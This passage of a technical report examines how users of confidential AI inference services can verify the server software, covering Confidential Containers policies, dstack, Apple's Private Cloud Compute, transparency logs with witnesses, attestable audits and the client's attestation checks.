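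- `ReadStreamRequest` lets it read the container's output, which could include logged prompts.
- `SetPolicyRequest` can let it replace the policy with a weaker one and then use any command.

The last one can undo a careful policy. The hash in the attestation report is fixed at launch, so the report would still show b853 even if the host later loaded different rules.

Operators can also introduce this problem by copying an example initdata file. Confidential Containers uses complete initdata files to illustrate its settings for download proxies and private registries, and the agent policies in those files allow all three commands. An operator who copied one for the proxy settings would give the host a way into the VM.

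#### Signed images

Confidential Containers can also require a signature on each image. A program in the VM downloads the image, checks the signature against an approved public key and refuses to run the image if the check fails. Red Hat's instructions allow a policy that accepts every image, signed or not, although Red Hat requires signature checks for production.

According to kvant.cloud, the signature ties the running code to its origin. However, it shows only who signed the image. As with AMD's ID block, an operator that holds the key can sign any version. Signatures suit an operator worried about a hacked registry, and they don't require a new policy for every release. A policy that specifies 91c0 is much stronger for a user who distrusts the operator.

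kvant.cloud's design puts the signature policy in the initdata, so changing the policy changes b853. The project's own example stores the policy and the public key in Trustee, where an administrator could replace them without changing the attestation report.

### dstack's compose hash

dstack, the open-source system that Phala's guide describes, replaces the agent policy with a fixed list. The operator describes the application in a Docker Compose file, a common format that lists containers with their commands, volumes and network ports. On TDX, software in the VM hashes a configuration document that includes this file and extends RTMR3 with the hash before it starts the containers. A verifier replays the event log, finds the compose hash and compares it with the hash of the document it has reviewed.

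The compose file pins the model server only if it specifies the image by digest:

```
services:
  model-server:
    image: registry.example/model-server@sha256:91c0
```

With a movable tag, the image could change without changing the compose hash. The hash also excludes the values of secret environment variables, which the operator supplies separately. If the model server had a setting that sent logs to an outside address, a reviewer would need to check that none of these variables could turn it on.

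A compose file is easier to review than a long policy meant to cover every command from Kubernetes. But a verifier has to check the earlier TDX registers before it can rely on RTMR3. For a single service like the one in the example, dstack's approach seems simpler to verify. Confidential Containers makes more sense for a company that already manages many applications with Kubernetes and is willing to maintain the policies.

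### Who runs Trustee?

Confidential Containers makes the workload provider, the party that supplies the application, responsible for providing the verifier or choosing someone to run it. For the chat service, this is the operator. This arrangement is reasonable if the operator wants to keep its model's weights from the cloud provider. It does little for a user who also distrusts the operator, because the operator could enter a modified image's measurement in RVPS or set Trustee's built-in policy that allows every request. Trustee also stores secrets as ordinary files by default. If one of them were the private key for the service's encrypted connections, the operator could copy it and impersonate the VM.

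The documentation says to run Trustee in a trusted environment, such as a local server, a third party's machine or another TEE. An independent third party would help, but the user would have to trust its staff and security. Running Trustee in a TEE could reduce the need for that trust, and the project says it is developing official support for this.

kvant.cloud already runs Trustee in IBM Hyper Protect, a service based on the TEE in IBM's mainframe processors, and calls the result "close to unbreakable". That seems too strong for a remote user. The TEE can keep administrators out of Trustee's memory, but an administrator with the right key can still change its policies and reference values through the normal interface. A user would need evidence of three things: which version of Trustee is running, which policies and values it applies, and who can change them.

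Operators may not even know which version of Trustee they are running. NVIDIA warns that the Docker configuration file in Trustee 0.21.0 downloads the latest images instead of the release's own, a problem like the one in 0.12.0. Operators can substitute the correct digests, which NVIDIA lists for all three services. An attestation report on Trustee would be of little use if nobody knew which build it should match.

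Edgeless Systems' Contrast lets users see more of this. Its verifier, the Coordinator, runs in its own confidential pod and uses a manifest that lists the accepted reference values and policy hashes. Users can check the Coordinator's attestation report and download the current and earlier manifests. dstack also runs its key service in a TEE, and the service can take its list of approved compose hashes from a public blockchain, where outsiders can see each change.

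In these designs, the user's own software, running outside the TEE, still has to check at least one attestation report against values that the operator can't silently change. Adding a second Trustee to verify the first wouldn't remove this need, because someone would then have to verify the second. The user's software could check the verifier's report, which is practical when one verifier covers hundreds of pods, or skip the verifier and check the model server's VM directly.

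Confidential Containers supports the direct method through an optional interface that lets a program in the pod request an attestation report with its own report data. The model server could include the hash of its public key in that data. Because of evidence factory attacks, the client would have to require b853 as well as 7be3.

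## Publishing every production image: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple keeps the reference values for its AI servers in a public log. These servers run Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which answers Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post announcing the service, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only transparency log. Users' devices would send data only to servers whose attested software was in that log.

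Apple designs the chips in the original PCC servers, writes the server software and makes the phones that check that software, so a PCC user has no independent verifier to rely on. Phones therefore require the software to be recorded in a log as well as signed by Apple, and Apple has promised to give outsiders a copy of every version to inspect.

### From a signed release to a phone's decision

Apple built the original PCC servers around its own chips. Each server runs a hardened subset of iOS and macOS directly on the machine rather than in a confidential VM. A release gets from Apple's build system to a phone's decision like this:

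1. Apple builds the release and signs its code.
2. Apple adds the release's measurements to the log.
3. A server boots the release. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the chip, loads a *trust cache*, which lists all the code that may run. Apple signs this list and approves it for that particular server, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
4. The server presents an attestation report with its measurements, along with a public key. The Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the matching private key.
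5. The phone requests some servers, and a load balancer returns a small selection.
6. The phone checks each server's certificate and looks for its measurements among the releases in the log.
7. The phone encrypts the request's key separately for each server that passes. A server running unlogged software can't decrypt the request.
8. Apple publishes the image, and researchers compare its measurements with the log entry.

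A log entry has to identify the software in the same form on every server, but Apple approves each server's software separately, in a signed file called an Image4 ticket, so creating an entry takes an extra step. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a revision of Apple's technical manual, the *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, on July 7, 2026. The contents list it reproduces includes an appendix on converting a ticket to a canonical form and constructing a release from it. The canonical form presumably leaves out details specific to one server, or identical software would need a new entry for every machine. The entry identifies the code by its measurements and doesn't contain the code itself. Apple's 2024 commitments don't include a source commit or a build record for each release.

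Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Apple probably wants the delay because PCC shares code with iOS, so an image with a security fix could reveal the flaw to attackers before iPhones have the same fix. Until Apple publishes the image, phones will accept a release that no outsider can examine, so Apple could in principle run a harmful one for almost three months. It could not later publish a harmless image in its place, because the measurements wouldn't match.

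The log would protect users much less if Apple could steer one person's requests to a compromised server. To prevent this, requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The credential that authorizes each request uses *blind signatures*, a method in which the signer can't later recognize what it signed. The load balancer therefore chooses servers without any information that identifies the user. Only a few servers can decrypt each request, so somebody who broke into one of them would get a small share of the traffic and couldn't target a particular user.

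### What researchers receive

Auditors and selected researchers got early access to PCC, and Apple opened the material to everyone in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes most of what is available:

- **Binary images.** Apple publishes the operating system, applications and all other executables of each production release. The images include the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader in unencrypted form, a first for any Apple platform.
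- **Source for selected components.** One project creates and checks attestation reports. Another includes the program on the user's device that enforces the log check. The rest include a filter on the logs that can leave a server, and the research tools themselves. A limited-use license governs all of this source.
- **Tools for the log.** Researchers can list releases, check that the log is consistent and download the binaries for each release.
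- **The Virtual Research Environment (VRE).** This boots a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory.

Applications and services run in the VRE exactly as they do on a PCC server, but Apple adapts the kernel and boot process for virtualization and supplies a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can send prompts to demonstration models, pause programs to inspect them, and change the software. They can't use the VRE to test a physical server, the network around it or the load balancer.

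Apple also pays for flaws. These were the maximum rewards in October 2024:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any system permission | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that exposes request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside PCC's protected area | $250,000 |
| The same kind of exposure by an attacker with a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
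| Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

A tenth of the top reward seems low for running unattested code, which would defeat the purpose of the log. The amounts may also be out of date, because *Security Bite Podcast* (Waichulis, 2026) discussed big changes that Apple was making to its bounty program in September.

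### Reading a binary instead of source code

With this material, an outsider can connect a server's attestation report to an exact set of files, but only partly to source code. In Imamura's notation, Apple publishes the artifact β(*e*) and lets anyone calculate its measurement, but keeps most of the source *e* private. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. Even where Apple has published source code, therefore, a researcher can't confirm that the released binaries were compiled from it.

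Reviewers must work out what a program does from its machine instructions. A disassembler makes the instructions readable, and a debugger shows what they do as the program runs. The work is slow because the compiler discards comments and rearranges the code. Apple's binaries also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that would help a reviewer find the important parts. Later releases take less effort because reviewers can compare the files with those of a release they already understand and concentrate on what changed.

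For some kinds of tampering, a binary is better evidence than source code. Neither the SolarWinds implant nor Thompson's compiler backdoor appears in the program's source, so someone reviewing only that source would miss them. The binary contains the malicious instructions, so a reviewer can look for them there without trusting the build system, although they may be hard to find.

Hidden intentions are easier to spot in source code than in a binary. Suppose someone changed the chat service's model server to save prompts from a few chosen customers. A reviewer reading the source might see a comparison with a list of account names, which in the binary could appear as a comparison of two unexplained numbers among millions of instructions. NCC Group (2025), which assessed Meta's AI message summaries for WhatsApp, concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and binary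 to be open source and covered by attestation. PCC falls short of that standard. Publishing images is a good substitute for a build record but a much weaker one for readable source.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for requests that need complex reasoning or agents that use tools. The models that handle these requests use technology from Google's Gemini family. Apple's own servers also continue to run PCC, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

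The new servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, and Google's Titan chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says the Titan chip helps ensure the integrity of the hardware and its boot process.

#### What the servers measure

A client of an ordinary confidential VM gets measurements of the guest and treats the host as a potential attacker. Apple also wants evidence about the host. Its trusted computing base includes everything from the firmware to the applications, including the host and guest operating systems, and its rules on transparency and administrator access apply to all of it. Apple does this because software on the host can attack a VM without reading its memory directly. A *side-channel attack*, for example, infers secrets from timing or other traces that a computation leaves.

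Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect this layer for ways it could spy on the VM. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla don't mention reproducible builds, though. Without such builds, a reviewer would have trouble matching the source code to the measured host software.

Apple's devices reject any software release that Apple hasn't cryptographically approved, so Google can't deploy its own version and have phones accept it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which should make it harder to add a tampered machine to the service unnoticed.

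For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who could forge statements from one vendor's hardware would still need to forge the other's. Apple doesn't promise this for every component. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the arrangement also requires users to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains.

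The two versions of PCC compare as follows:

| | Apple's servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| **Main hardware** | Apple silicon | Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| **Roots of trust** | Apple's Secure Enclave and Secure Boot | Technologies from Google, Intel and NVIDIA |
| **Who operates the data center** | Apple | Google |
| **Where software runs** | Directly on the server | In confidential VMs, on a host that is also measured |
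| **What protects the attested keys** | The Secure Enclave | A separate confidential VM with no external inputs |
| **Readable source** | Selected components, under Apple's license | An open-source host stack |
| **Research access** | The VRE on a Mac | Public tools and live servers in research mode, both promised in June 2026 |
| **Who approves the software** | Apple | Apple |

#### How complete it is

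Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud version would move gradually toward the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ nevertheless describes it as cryptographic proof that no operator can access users' data at any point. NVIDIA tells users that nobody, including the system's builders, can look at their data. Both descriptions were premature while some protections were still missing, and both claim more than attestation can prove.

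According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić has proposed four levels of security for cloud AI. Level 0 relies mostly on company policy, and level 1 adds auditable, isolated servers. Level 2 adds public verification and prevents the operator from targeting particular users. Level 3 also requires defences against sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampering with the hardware supply chain. The scale explains why Apple wanted more than an ordinary confidential VM. However, a high rating would still need outside confirmation because Apple wrote the scale.

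InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, an enterprise systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government gave Google an order that Apple would have fought. An order to Google alone couldn't make phones accept different software, because Google can't approve that software. But Google controls the buildings, so a government could force it to allow physical access to a server. An attacker with that access would still have trouble finding a particular person's requests if the rules against targeting worked as designed.

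Apple promised that a Security Guide update later in 2026 would cover the Google Cloud version. The July revision doesn't appear to be that update. It has chapters on many new applications, but none of the titles or descriptions that ConductAtlas lists mention Google Cloud. In November, Husain and Nguyen still cited the June announcement for their account of the Google Cloud version.

The revised guide shows that PCC has become harder to review. One chapter covers servers that check other servers' attestations for the phone. Another describes an agent that keeps limited information between requests during a conversation. Apple originally promised that PCC would delete a user's data after each response, so reviewers now also have to check what data the agent retains and when it deletes that data.

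### The flaw in darwin-init

The best evidence that publication helps is CVE-2026-20685, a flaw the researcher Drinor found with the VRE. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the security firm Sentry's account of the work, reports that Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

The fault was a *path traversal* in darwin-init, the first program to start after the kernel on a PCC server. In a path traversal, a program uses the file names inside an archive without checking them, so a malicious archive can make it write files outside the intended folder. Darwin-init has full administrator rights and downloads and installs *cryptexes*, the signed bundles that contain PCC's operating system and services.

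A function that should have validated the configuration of these bundles was empty in the published source. The configuration could also omit a bundle's digest, and the program would then install the bundle without checking it. An outsider with only the source couldn't have known whether the production binary had the same flaw, but the VRE let Drinor test it on a genuine PCC image.

In the test, the flaw made it possible to redirect operating data from the server to an outside address. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists application names, request identifiers, response times and token counts among the exposed data, but not the text of prompts. Token counts reveal roughly how long a prompt is.

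Attestation apparently would not have detected the attack. It covered the approved software but not files on the server's writable disk, and those files could change how the software behaved. A phone therefore might not have been able to distinguish a modified server from a clean one.

The chat service could have the same problem if its model server read settings from a writable disk, which 7be3 doesn't cover. The operator could keep important settings on the read-only disk that 7be3 covers, or extend a runtime measurement register with them before the server reads them. If a setting has to change without a new measurement, the measured software should accept only values that reviewers have judged safe.

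MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes an attacker with a privileged position on the network and lists PCC release 5E290.3 as the fixed version. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation. The need for a privileged position is less reassuring for PCC than it would be for many other services, because PCC promises to protect users even from Apple's own staff, some of whom might have such access.

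### What outsiders found on the phone's side

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the PCC software on iPhones and Macs and experimented with the live service. They confirmed that the devices use the published protocol and that PCC's answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This evidence is useful because Apple also writes the program that checks the log.

They also found differences between Apple's description and the service. PCC uses a longer-lived token to obtain batches of one-time tokens, which authorize requests without identifying the user. In their experiments:

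- They could use the same one-time token between two and five times.
- The service accepted one-time tokens with another device's longer-lived token, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together.
- The service accepted a longer-lived token after the researchers had replaced its signature with zeros. The published source contains a signature check, but it did not seem to be active.

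These faults didn't reveal anyone's prompts, and an attacker still needed a valid one-time token. But the missing signature check shows why published source code can mislead. A reviewer could find the check in the code and reasonably conclude that the service performs it. If a setting turns the check off, reading the binary may not reveal this either.

The design itself also creates a privacy risk, because each one-time token contains a value that can link it to the longer-lived token, and so to other requests from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving only the server that processes the request all the parts needed to make the link. The user therefore depends on that server's software not to make or keep the link.

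### Who checks Apple?

Apple runs the log, so it could try to show one phone a version containing a special release while researchers see a version without it. The log's structure would expose the difference to anyone who compared the two. Apple's tools let researchers check their own view, and users can look at the record on their devices, but few users are likely to compare it with what researchers see. Independent organizations that regularly compared and signed the current state of the log would be a stronger safeguard.

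A log entry also can't show that a measurement came from a genuine server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key held outside a real PCC server, it could use that key to sign a report containing an honest release's measurements. The phone would find those measurements in the log and send the request.

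For its own hardware, Apple relies on outside witnesses to answer this objection. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and several teams check it again at the data center. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process, and Apple then certifies the server's keys. Apple (2026) also published an audit report, which it describes as an independent examination of whether its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers worked throughout the year to April 2026. Users still have to trust the auditor and the observer, so the objection seems hardest to answer for Apple's own servers. Using two independent vendors on Google Cloud answers it better for the components this covers.

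Publishing the images also helps only if someone examines them. The record for CVE-2026-20685 lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected. If the flaw was there from the start, it remained for about a year and a half after Apple made the images available to everyone. Few people have the skills to examine an operating system without its source code, and PCC releases keep changing.

On the other hand, outsiders might never have found the flaw without the images and the VRE. Publishing the images also discourages deliberate spying by Apple, since researchers can keep copies and might discover a backdoor years later. It deters accidental flaws less well, because nobody at Apple knows about them. Rewards help uncover those flaws, and so would paying specialists to review every release instead of waiting for volunteers.

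*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation also can't rule out backdoors. Husain and Nguyen illustrated the problem with two small test servers that used a simulated hardware key and log. Both servers processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical images, but one also kept data that let the researchers reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel versions of the photographs almost perfectly.

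The hidden data took about 48 KB, roughly the size of the small color image itself at four bytes per value, so saving the image would have taken about the same space. The test left out important parts of PCC, which has no general-purpose logging and makes data on its writable disk unreadable after a full reboot. No one in the test inspected the second server's program either, and Apple publishes its images to allow that kind of inspection.

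Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what a server can store permanently and where it can send data. This would also make binary review easier, because a reviewer could focus on the few ways data could leave the server or remain after a request, instead of trying to prove that nothing in the program ever learns from the data.

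## Choosing what to publish when some code stays private

Few operators want to publish everything that runs on their servers. The chat service's model server might contain scheduling methods that make it cheaper to run than a rival's, and a program that detects misuse is easier to evade once attackers can read it. These reasons apply only to some components, so the operator can decide separately for each one. The disk of image version 7 contains the model server's digest, 91c0, but not its code. The operator could therefore publish the whole image, which would let anyone calculate 7be3, and keep the model server's container private.

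The table lists the choices from most to least open. In every case, the client also has to trust the chip maker and check the attestation report.

| What the operator publishes | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must believe | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source with a reproducible build | The running program came from this source | The compiler is sound and somebody competent has read the source | Rivals can copy the code, and every release has to rebuild identically |
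| Source with signed provenance | A known build platform recorded this source for the running program | The same, and the platform recorded the build honestly | Rivals can copy the code |
| Binary images only | Which instructions the server runs | Reviewers would find harmful behavior without the source | Research tools and rewards, and rivals can study the binaries |
| Digests in a public log, with images for selected reviewers | The client's version is in the public log | The reviewers are skilled and independent | A new review for each release |
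| Proof that private code has a stated property | A known tool reached a stated verdict on the source of the running program | The tool works and its verdict covers the harm that matters | Running builds and audits inside TEEs |

Signed provenance takes much less work to add than a reproducible build, so it is a sensible first step for an operator that already publishes its source.

If only selected reviewers see the images, nobody else can repeat their work. Each reviewer should at least calculate the digest of the image it examined and publish that digest in a signed statement. Otherwise a client can't tell whether the review covered the image now running or an earlier release.

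### What AI services publish

Confer, a chat service from Signal co-creator Moxie Marlinspike, is one of the more open services. It said in January 2026 that anyone could reproduce its published server software byte for byte, and that it signed each release and recorded it in a transparency log.

Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, combines public code with automated builds and a log. Its browser software includes a version of Sigstore's checks, so its approach is closest to publishing source with signed provenance. In October 2026, Tinfoil described replacing about a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of assembly written for its own machines, partly by moving work from startup into the build. Reviewers therefore have far less firmware to read, but the build matters more. Tinfoil also hosts models that other companies have released openly, such as gpt-oss-120b,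 so it has less to keep secret than a company serving its own frontier model.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute publishes binary images. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, is closer to the fourth choice. Under Meta's 2025 design, the WhatsApp app compares a server's measurements with a ledger that another company runs. NCC Group and Trail of Bits have both reviewed the system. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction in one program could add a backdoor. Meta had made some progress by the end of 2025, but its builds were still not fully reproducible.

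Outsiders have even less to examine in Google's Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's TPUs. *OpenPcc* describes it as closed source with no binary available for inspection. Users therefore depend heavily on a single audit by NCC Group, of which Google has released a summary.

The AI company Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Each customer gets a separate deployment on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report. Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, holds the registered reference values and checks whether a VM matches the approved configuration when it boots. This should expose a cloud provider that substitutes other software, but it doesn't show what the approved software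 does. Kerner couldn't establish whether verification happens once at boot or for every request.

Cohere plans to open-source the full serving stack so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. That would be a large improvement, but the auditors' findings would apply only to the code they read. Customers would still need a reproducible build or provenance to connect that code to what runs in their own VM.

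OpenAI's plans are less clear. In August 2026, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. It promised a technical white paper in September, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to one. Private Inference is a separate part of the same privacy program, which OpenAI introduced on September 29. According to Faisal, it was still an Alpha product in late November, with no date for general availability.

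Faisal writes that customers can independently verify the security of OpenAI's hardware environments. But neither that article nor OpenAI's August post describes any outside access to source code, images or reference values. Without that access, a customer could confirm only that OpenAI had approved the software.

This is how the services compared in December 2026, using the most recent information available for each:

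| Service | Status | What outsiders can examine | Closest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confer | Running | Source, reproducible images and logged releases | Source with a reproducible build |
| Tinfoil | Running | Source, automated builds and a log | Source with signed provenance |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Running | Binary images, a log and some source | Binary images |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Running | A ledger of digests and reports from two security firms | Logged digests with selected reviewers |
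| Google's Private AI Compute | Running | A summary of one audit | Selected reviewers only |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Confidential version running since September; open source planned | Attestation reports, for customers | Registered digests, with the source still closed |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Alpha test with a few customers | A white paper on the related safety system | Unclear |

### Limiting what private code can do

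Private code is less dangerous if public code controls everything it can send out. Suppose the chat service has a private misuse detector. The public software in image version 7 could run the detector in a sandbox with no network or disk access and pass on only the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI describes similarly limited signals for its own system.

If the sandbox allows 63 different alerts, the detector has 64 possible outputs for each request, including no alert, so a malicious detector could encode at most 6 bits of the prompt in its output. Over a thousand requests, that is 750 bytes, enough for a paragraph of text, so the public software should also limit how many alerts leave the VM. It should release them on a fixed schedule too, because the detector could encode more information in their timing.

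Private model weights can be fairly safe for a similar reason. If their file format can't contain executable code, the weights affect the answers but can't send data anywhere by themselves. This protection is weaker when the model is an agent that can use outside tools, because its output determines what is sent to them.

### Proving a property without showing the code

A sandbox with such a narrow output doesn't suit the model server, which has to read whole prompts and write whole answers. *Attestable Audit* proposes another way to keep such a program private, in which software inside a TEE examines the source code and the processor signs the result.

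Suppose the model server's private source has the digest 3ac9 and its build settings have the digest 58e1, both invented. The operator would do the following:

1. It gives the source and settings to an attested builder, which compiles them inside a TEE and produces container 91c0.
2. It gives the same source and settings to an *attestable auditor*, a program in another TEE that runs the chosen checks. These could include static analysis, which examines code without running it, fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, an AI code review, or the checking of a formal proof.
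3. It sends the client the two resulting certificates, each signed by the hardware.

The certificates contain these links:

```
build:  source 3ac9 + settings 58e1  ->  container 91c0
audit:  source 3ac9 + settings 58e1  ->  verdict, under stated audit settings
```

The client checks both signatures and confirms that the source digests and settings match. It then checks that the attested VM runs container 91c0. If the operator had audited a cleaner version of the program, the digests would differ. The client sees the verdict and the audit settings, but never the source or the container.

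The builder and the auditor can't be private as well, because the client needs to calculate their measurements for itself.

The method can also apply to model weights. An auditor could test how well private weights resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take over the model, and certify the score. An open-source server would then load the weights and include their digest in its attestation evidence. Tinfoil reports a related use from June 2026, when Pour Demain ran interpretability tests on a 744-billion-parameter model in Tinfoil's containers without seeing the weights.

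#### What the prototype tested

The prototype covers only one part of the proposal, the creation of an audit certificate. It checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security problems in Python code, inside an SGX enclave. It then produces a valid attestation report that ties the results to the script's digest. It doesn't test the attested build or the client's comparison of the two certificates. The prototype shows that an existing tool can run this way, but gives little idea of the resources required for a long fuzzing campaign or for an AI review that needs a confidential GPU.

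#### What the auditor can miss

The certificate proves that the tool produced the stated result, but the tool may be poor at detecting the harm the client is worried about. Bandit looks for known patterns, so a model server that deliberately sent each prompt to an ordinary web address might pass. A clean fuzzing result means only that none of the inputs tried caused a failure.

The operator also chooses which certificates to show. It could run ten audits and present only the one that passed, so *Attestable Audit* recommends that clients specify the audits and settings they require. This helps, but a dishonest operator could still use the public settings to test a backdoor in private and revise it until the required audit no longer detected it.

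Other problems lie outside the audited code. A library loaded at runtime can change without changing the container, so the VM's own measurements have to cover it. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor after the audit approved the source. Somebody with physical access to the machine might extract its attestation key and forge certificates, an attack that researchers have demonstrated with less than $1,000 of equipment. For this reason, the paper recommends that a neutral party host the builder and auditor. It suggests a cloud provider, which is awkward for a client that also distrusts the cloud host.

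If the chip maker revokes the firmware version a TEE was running when it issued a certificate, the operator has to repeat the build or audit on updated machines. Unless the build is reproducible, rebuilding may produce a different container, which the operator then has to deploy.

The method seems most useful for narrow properties that a tool can verify, for example by formally proving that no prompt reaches the logging code. It would provide weak evidence for a broad promise that the model server respects privacy.

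### What a log adds to a list of digests

If an operator only published its list of approved digests on its website, it could show one targeted user an extra entry, serve that user a special image, and delete the entry afterwards.

Building the values into the client, as jer and extro do, makes this harder. It works as long as all users get the same client, but an operator that can send one person a special update can put different values in it. Every change to the server's measurement also requires a new client release. With a transparency log, the operator can update its servers without updating the client, and any image that the client accepts is publicly recorded. This works only if the client checks that the entry is in the log, everyone sees the same log, and somebody inspects it.

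#### Inclusion proofs

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log without requiring the client to download all of it. Most logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree and sign its root. Suppose the log has eight entries and 7be3 is in the sixth. The log server sends the client the hash of entry 5, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. The client calculates:

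```
entries 5-6  =  H(entry 5 || entry 6)
entries 5-8  =  H(entries 5-6 || entries 7-8)
root         =  H(entries 1-4 || entries 5-8)
```

If the result matches the signed root, 7be3 is in that tree. This proof needs only 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

Some logs respond to a new entry with a signed promise to add it later. A client that accepts the promise could send a prompt to the special image before anyone else can see the entry, so it should require proof that the entry is already in the log.

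#### Witnesses

An operator that runs its own log, as Apple does, could show the targeted user a separate version of the tree that contains the special image, with a valid inclusion proof and signature.

*Witnesses* are independent organizations that guard against this. Each one keeps a record of the last root it signed. Before signing a new root, it checks a *consistency proof*, which shows that the new tree contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. An honest witness that has signed one version of the tree will therefore not sign a conflicting one.

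The number of signatures that clients require determines how many witnesses must cheat to get two conflicting trees accepted. If there are five witnesses and every client requires three signatures, the two trees need six signatures between them. At least one witness would have to sign both, so a single dishonest witness could be enough. If clients require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but clients would stop accepting new roots when two witnesses are offline.

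#### Someone who watches

Witnesses check that the log is consistent, but they don't evaluate the software in it. If the operator adds the special image to the one public log, the proofs and signatures will all be valid. Somebody has to notice the entry and ask what it is for. If the log contains only digests, the operator can describe the image as an urgent fix, and an outsider can't check that claim.

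More informative log entries would help. *Attestable Audit* discusses a *code transparency service*, a log that records signed claims about source releases, builds, reviews and deployed software, and returns a receipt for each claim. A client could then refuse any release that lacks a receipt for an independent review, even if the image stays private.

For the smaller providers of private inference, this work falls mostly to volunteers. Miller reports that a 2025 audit of dstack is the only professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice use. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July 2026. Its reviewers noted in August that some administrative controls required no password, but they missed the two flaws that an attacker used to exploit those controls in November. The reviewers had access to the open-source code, whereas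 a log of digests alone would have shown them how many releases there were but not that the controls lacked a password.

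## Checking the chain before sending a prompt

Published images and logs protect a user only if the user's client checks the server against them before it sends anything. The client must already have the chip makers' root certificates, the public keys of the log and its witnesses, a minimum firmware level, and a provenance policy. The untrusted server can supply everything else, because the client can check the signatures and hashes.

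### The checks in order

For the chat service on SEV-SNP, the client would do the following:

1. It opens a connection and sends a random nonce. The VM replies with its public key, an attestation report, the GPU's evidence and the certificates needed to check them.
2. It checks the report's signature. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key of this particular chip. None of the certificates may be on AMD's list of revoked ones.
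3. It rejects the report if the guest policy allows debugging or the processor's firmware is below the minimum level.
4. It compares the launch measurement with its reference values.
5. It confirms that the measurement is in the log, and that the provenance behind it lists the approved commit and builder.
6. It checks the GPU's evidence up to NVIDIA's root certificate and compares the GPU's measurements with their reference values.
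7. It hashes the VM's public key together with the nonce and compares the result with report data.
8. If every check has passed, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

The client should not send login credentials before step 8 either, because an impostor could use them. The solstone client, from the journaling company that jer and extro describe, withholds credentials and content until its checks pass.

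*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how their product, Cocos AI, carries out step 7. Cocos AI lets several parties compute on shared data inside confidential VMs. Its client sends a nonce of 64 random bytes, and the VM generates a new key pair for every connection. The VM then requests a report with the SHA3-512 hash of the public key and the nonce in its report data field. The hash is 64 bytes long, so it fills the field exactly, and one comparison checks both the key and the nonce.

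The key gives most of the protection against replay, because an attacker who resends last week's report can't read the prompt without last week's private key. The nonce matters if that key has since leaked, or if the machine's firmware level was acceptable when the processor signed the report but isn't now. Some services are still adding this check. Tinfoil's documentation, for example, lists freshness checks as a beta feature, along with the option to pin a particular release.

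Step 5 is difficult because provenance lists the digest of the image file, while the report contains a different value, 7be3. A phone can't reasonably download an 8 GB disk image to calculate one from the other. The log entry should therefore contain both values, and auditors should repeat the calculation and sign the result. The client can reuse the result of the provenance check for later connections to the same release, but it needs a new attestation report for each connection.

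Step 6 alone doesn't show that the GPU is attached to this VM, so the client still relies on the measured software to check that.

### One run that passes and one that fails

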